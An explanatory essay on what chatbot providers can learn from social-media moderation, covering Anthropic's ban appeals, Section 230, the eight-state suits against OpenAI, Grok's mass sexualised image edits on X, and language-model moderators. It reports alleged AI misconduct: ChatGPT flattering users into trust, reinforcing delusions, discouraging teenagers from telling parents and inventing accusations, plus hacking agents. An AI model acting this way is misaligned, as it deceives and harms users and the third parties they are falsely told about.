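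As with YouTube's removals, the true figure probably lies between these two. If wrongly banned users were ten times as likely to appeal as other banned users, and reviewers decided every appeal correctly, about 133,000 bans, or 1.2%, would have been wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether ten is realistic. Fraudsters with hundreds of accounts may not appeal every ban, and innocent people who rarely used Claude may not appeal either.

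Reviewers make mistakes, and they may reverse a justified ban to give someone a second chance. Some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. Reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed would give Anthropic a much better estimate of how many bans are mistaken.

Anthropic's page does not explain the higher success rate. User growth could explain more bans, but not why a larger share of appeals succeeded. Changes in the listed rules are not enough to explain it either. For early 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, but the success rate in that period was only 3.3%.

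Anthropic may have enforced its regional policy much more heavily in 2026. Its help page lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. Software could mistake the location of someone travelling or using a VPN, and that person could probably prove where they live more easily than a novelist could prove the intent behind a violent scene. Many such mistakes would raise the success rate of appeals, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

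Anthropic may instead have introduced a less accurate detector or lowered a threshold. On YouTube, the success rate of appeals doubled in 2020 when software removed more videos without human review. Or the reviewers may have become more careful or more generous, in which case the higher rate would not mean that the bans had got worse.

Anthropic could narrow down the cause by publishing the number of bans, appeals and reversals for each rule and detection method. If most of the 42,000 reversals involved location, the regional policy would be the likely explanation. Anthropic could also check whether the reviewers had changed their standards by having current staff judge a sample of appeals from 2025 without seeing the original decisions.

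## What carries over from platforms to generated output

Appeals are one of several platform methods that depend on features of a public post that a private chat lacks.

People are more likely to learn of a false accusation against them when it appears in a social media post than in a chatbot's answer. If a man falsely posts that a café owner served spoiled meat, the owner will probably hear about it and can report the post or sue the man. If a chatbot invents the same accusation when a tourist asks about the café, the tourist has no reason to doubt it. Nobody else sees the answer, so the owner never learns why the tourist stayed away.

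The person who reads a chatbot's answer is usually the one who asked for it. A fraudster who requests a phishing e-mail will not object to it, and the people who later receive it are not in the chat.

In other ways a provider is better placed than a social network. It can check or change an answer before anyone sees it, while social networks usually publish a post first. It also controls the model that writes the answers. If the model keeps inventing accusations against restaurants, the provider can retrain it or edit its instructions, whereas a social network has no comparable control over what its users write. But this control also means that a provider's mistakes can spread further. One edit to Grok's system prompt, for example, affected replies to unrelated questions across X.

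### Platform methods applied to chatbots

| Method | Does it carry over? | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | For fixed strings only | A model can express the same idea in countless ways | A list can stop a chatbot from giving out a known scam site's address, but not from writing a new scam |
| Hash matching | For uploads, rarely for new output | A new picture has no fingerprint on any list | A known abuse photo matches when a user uploads it for editing |
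| Classifiers | Yes, after retraining | They can judge new text, but prompts differ from posts | OpenAI's early models trained on tweets and similar text did badly on its customers' longer texts |
| User reports | Poorly, when the harm falls on someone else | The only witness usually wanted the answer | Nobody in the chat objects to a convincing phishing e-mail |
| Outsourced review | For some cases | Chats are private and can be very long | A contractor can recognise a nude photograph in seconds, but not a delusion that grew over a month |
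| Seller verification | For risky capabilities | Most users have no need to identify themselves | A laboratory proves that it is legitimate before the provider relaxes a filter on biology |
| Account penalties | Yes, with limits | A ban prevents later requests but cannot take back an answer | A banned fraudster still has the e-mails and may open another account |

Reports work better when the output harms the user and the user notices. They also work when someone publishes the output, because the victim can complain to the website. But the website may remove a fake photograph without telling the company whose model made it. That company could learn more by accepting complaints from people who have no account with it. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, consulted lawyers.

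Outsourced review of chats also lets strangers read what users may have told nobody else. This is a good reason to have software select only a narrow set of chats for review, even though a social network of the same size might employ thousands of reviewers.

### Identity checks as a form of seller verification

Amazon verifies the people who want to sell but lets anyone browse. A chatbot provider can similarly answer everyday questions for anyone and check only the users who want help with something that could do serious damage. Anthropic already checks the organisations it exempts from its weapons classifiers.

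According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), Anthropic also began asking some users in April for a government ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and a live selfie. The company said it did so in a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and stores the documents, and Anthropic said it does not train its models on them. Some users objected strongly, including one who compared the situation to *1984*.

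Amazon checks sellers' identities before their first listing, whereas this check usually follows suspicious behaviour, so it cannot prevent the first harmful request. It can make bans harder to evade, because a banned fraudster needs someone else's documents to pass the next check. But an ID does not reveal intent, so a qualified chemist who wants to poison someone can still pass.

Checking everyone's ID would also do more harm than it does on a marketplace. A seller expects to give bank details to get paid, while someone who asks an AI model about a sexually transmitted infection has a good reason to stay anonymous. The argument for an ID check is therefore strongest where few people need the capability and a single misuse could kill many.

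### Who is responsible for the words

Section 230 shields a company from claims over information that someone else provided, but not over its own. Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as its provider. The dispute over chatbots is mostly about whether a company is at least partly responsible for creating what its model writes.

One argument for protection is that the user prompts every answer and sometimes dictates it. If a user types an insult and asks the chatbot to translate it, the insult is plainly the user's. The model also learned from other people's writing, and an answer based on a web search may closely follow the pages it cites, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. Another argument is that, without protection, a provider that could be sued over any of a billion answers might refuse to discuss medicine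 or living people at all.

The main argument against Section 230 protection is that often nobody else wrote the words. ChatGPT could list Hood among those guilty of bribery even if no website had reported that he was. The victim of a false post can sue its author, but the victim of an invented answer might have nobody to sue if Section 230 covered it. The AI company also chose the training data and the system prompt and could have filtered the answer before anyone saw it, whereas Prodigy had no such control over its members' posts.

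The case for legal protection seems stronger for text that the model quotes from someone else than for statements it invents. Courts could treat the two differently, even within one answer. For example, if a summary accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake and then adds an invented accusation, a court could protect the repeated mistake but not the accusation.

If the law treats a chatbot company as the author of its output, the company, unlike Prodigy, could not avoid a publisher's liability by filtering nothing. Liability would therefore encourage more filtering, and the likelier danger is that the company would block too much.

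Few court decisions address the question directly. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI generated. The decision lets the case continue but does not make Google liable.

In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected that the section's main benefit had been to end baseless cases as early as possible. If that benefit shrinks, Section 230 will be less useful to chatbot companies, even if courts decide it covers generated text.

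### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an account of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

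The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. The states also object to AI agents that hacked other companies, the Associated Press reported in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026).

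No court has yet tested these allegations. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

The suits rely on consumer-protection law and mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. This approach focuses on the company's own statements and design, but it may not avoid Section 230. In September a federal judge in California dismissed a suit that accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it carried fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, as Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering'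 App Scams, For Now* reported. The important difference is that outside developers made those apps, while ChatGPT produced the answers in the states' complaints.

OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It mentioned parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in its models, and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

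The timing of the incidents in the complaints may help OpenAI, because all of them may date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states answer that the new version may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews children's media, reported in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they were fixed.

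Such suits have changed products before. Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026 also required stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The coalition against OpenAI is so far much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who took part in the litigation against Meta in 2023.

### Grok's sexualised images on X

The distinction between a private answer and a public post disappeared on X at the end of 2025. xAI owned both Grok and X. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

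In late December Elon Musk announced a feature for editing pictures on X with one click. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. On 31 December Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

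Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual.

| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million |
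| AI Forensics | Images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 25 December to 1 January | 53% contained people in "minimal attire" |

The last result comes from Computer Weekly. The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. Conger and colleagues looked only for women and intended their estimate to be conservative. The second estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), included anyone in swimwear or underwear. The Center did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many people had consented or whether a picture had been sexual before Grok edited it.

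The Center's sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which the Center estimated a total of about 23,000. Allowing for sampling error, the total could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Center's definition includes a child in a swimsuit, which may not meet the legal test for child sexual abuse material. The Center did not describe all of the images as such material, although some later accounts do. Even a fraction of 23,000 would be a very large number of illegal images in 11 days.

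Grok averaged nearly half a million images a day at the peak. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, checking them all before publication would have taken about 1,360 hours a day, or 226 people reviewing for six hours each. Software could have done most of this checking. The reporters used two AI models to find sexualised pictures of women after they were posted, and xAI could have run similar checks before Grok posted anything. No classifier can tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, but xAI could have blocked all edits that undressed a real person, even though this would have prevented some users from altering photographs of themselves this way.

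Staffing may explain part of the failure. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### What X changed

On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still make them. About a week later, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this ban as covering all users, but only where such images are illegal.

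Grok then stopped fulfilling most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X had therefore done more to reduce the number of sexualised images appearing in public than to limit Grok's ability to make them.

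The company placed responsibility on its users. X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to the clearing house NCMEC, according to Techdirt. xAI has also sued a user, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports.

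Punishing users is reasonable when they deliberately request illegal pictures, but it doesn't settle whether xAI is also responsible. A user contributes to the result by supplying a photograph and an instruction, but xAI's model generated the picture and xAI's account published it. People depicted in such images have sued xAI. A plaintiff in a proposed class action from August 2026 also alleges that the company used abusive output to train Grok further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

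### Regulators have not reached a final decision

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether X had protected people from illegal content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. When X announced its new limits, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but continued the investigation.

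In February Ofcom concluded that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, and announced that its researchers would test Grok on X with their own accounts. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornography. A private chatbot that made the same deepfakes might therefore fall outside the Act, even though victims would be less likely to find out about them.

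On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and X's handling of complaints. Ofcom had found that some users could reach pornography without verifying their age, and X had since changed its systems. Ofcom then began deciding whether X had broken the law.

The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also still open in early December. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. OpenAI faces a similar dispute over how much of ChatGPT its risk assessment must cover.

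Vergnolle's article appeared in the week that an EU ban on tools that create fake nude images took effect. She doubts whether new rules help much if regulators do not enforce existing ones. In the United States, xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against such tools. Masnick dislikes the tools but considers the law too broad. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reported that the judge asked why the company had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent.

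### The Take It Down Act

Under the Take It Down Act, a victim in the United States can demand the removal of an intimate image published without consent. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a covered platform must take down the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this removal duty since 19 May 2026.

The duty applies to pictures made or altered with AI as well as to real ones. Victims do not need an account on the platform. According to the FTC's guidance, a violation can lead to a civil penalty of $53,088. The agency also recommends hashing removed images to stop people from uploading them again, and sharing the hashes with other platforms.

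Under the Take It Down Act, a covered platform is generally one that mainly provides a forum for users' content or regularly publishes intimate images without consent. FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) reported that X was among the companies that received a letter about the deadline. The FTC has also prepared a warning letter for services it suspects of breaking the removal rule, and the letter's file name refers to "nudify" tools.

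This procedure copies the notices that marketplaces accept from brand owners, so it works when a picture is public and the victim knows about it. It is much less effective against a generator that can make another picture in seconds. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute in early January, a rate that would add nearly 550,000 in 48 hours. A new version of a picture is not an identical copy, so the victim might have to report each one. If a user makes the picture in a private chat and keeps it there, the victim has no link to report, and only the provider can prevent the harm.

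### Content moderation as a guide or a warning

Gahntz thinks chatbot companies can learn from social networks, though he calls platform moderation "still awful". He recommends that they explain their rules, open their systems to researchers, and consider reporting how often they reject prompts and why. Anthropic's counts of bans and appeals provide some of this transparency, but they cover accounts, not blocked answers.

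He also describes a company that developed its rules much as Facebook had. In 2022 someone uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on a far-right message board, to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Many members objected, and the company eventually blocked downloads of the model. Some then complained of censorship. Hugging Face later expanded its code of conduct and published guidelines for similar cases.

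Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early rulebook, told an audience at Harvard in March 2024 that content moderation "doesn't work very well". Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* summarises his reasons: outsourced moderators are typically badly paid, poorly trained and traumatised by the material, and the automated systems of the time were as bad as people at understanding irony and context.

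Recent enforcement supports some of that pessimism. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from millions of scam advertisements, which people in the EU had seen billions of times (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest these preliminary findings. The Commission suggested verifying advertisers, making it easier to report scams in bulk and training reviewers better.

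All three are standard platform methods, and the Commission evidently thinks they would work if Meta applied them properly. If it is right, past failures of moderation are due less to the methods than to companies' unwillingness to pay for them. Similarly, X already had rules and moderators when xAI released a Grok feature that overwhelmed them, and xAI restricted the feature only after an outcry.

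### Willner's proposal to moderate with language models

Willner proposed that platforms give a language model their written rules and have it judge each post. He was not a neutral observer, because he had worked for OpenAI for two and a half years and was developing smaller, cheaper models for this task with Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Facebook's work on elections and civic life.

When a social network changes a rule, a language model can apply the new text at once, whereas retraining reviewers can take months. The model could also tell a user which rule a post breaks and suggest a version that complies. Replacing outsourced reviewers would spare many of them from disturbing material.

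The evidence for using language models as moderators was modest in 2024. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4 judged content about as well as lightly trained people but worse than experienced, well-trained moderators. Just Security also objected that models can invent facts and absorb prejudice from their training data, and that people still have to label disturbing examples to train the models' filters. It added that governments could use a more efficient moderator to silence critics.

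Later results partly support the proposal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy much as Willner proposed, though trained classifiers can still be more accurate. The strongest evidence for the proposal is Meta's report that its new systems outperformed its review teams on adult sexual solicitation, even though Meta chose which results to report.

The benefits for users are less certain. A model can write an explanation for every decision, but these explanations are not always reliable. A confidently worded explanation that cites the wrong rule could mislead both the user and the person who reviews the appeal.

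Willner was mainly concerned with posts that people write. When a language model checks another model's answer, the two may have learned the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same company. If both learned a false story about the café owner, the checker will approve an answer that repeats it. A provider can look for shared mistakes by running another company's checker on the same answers.
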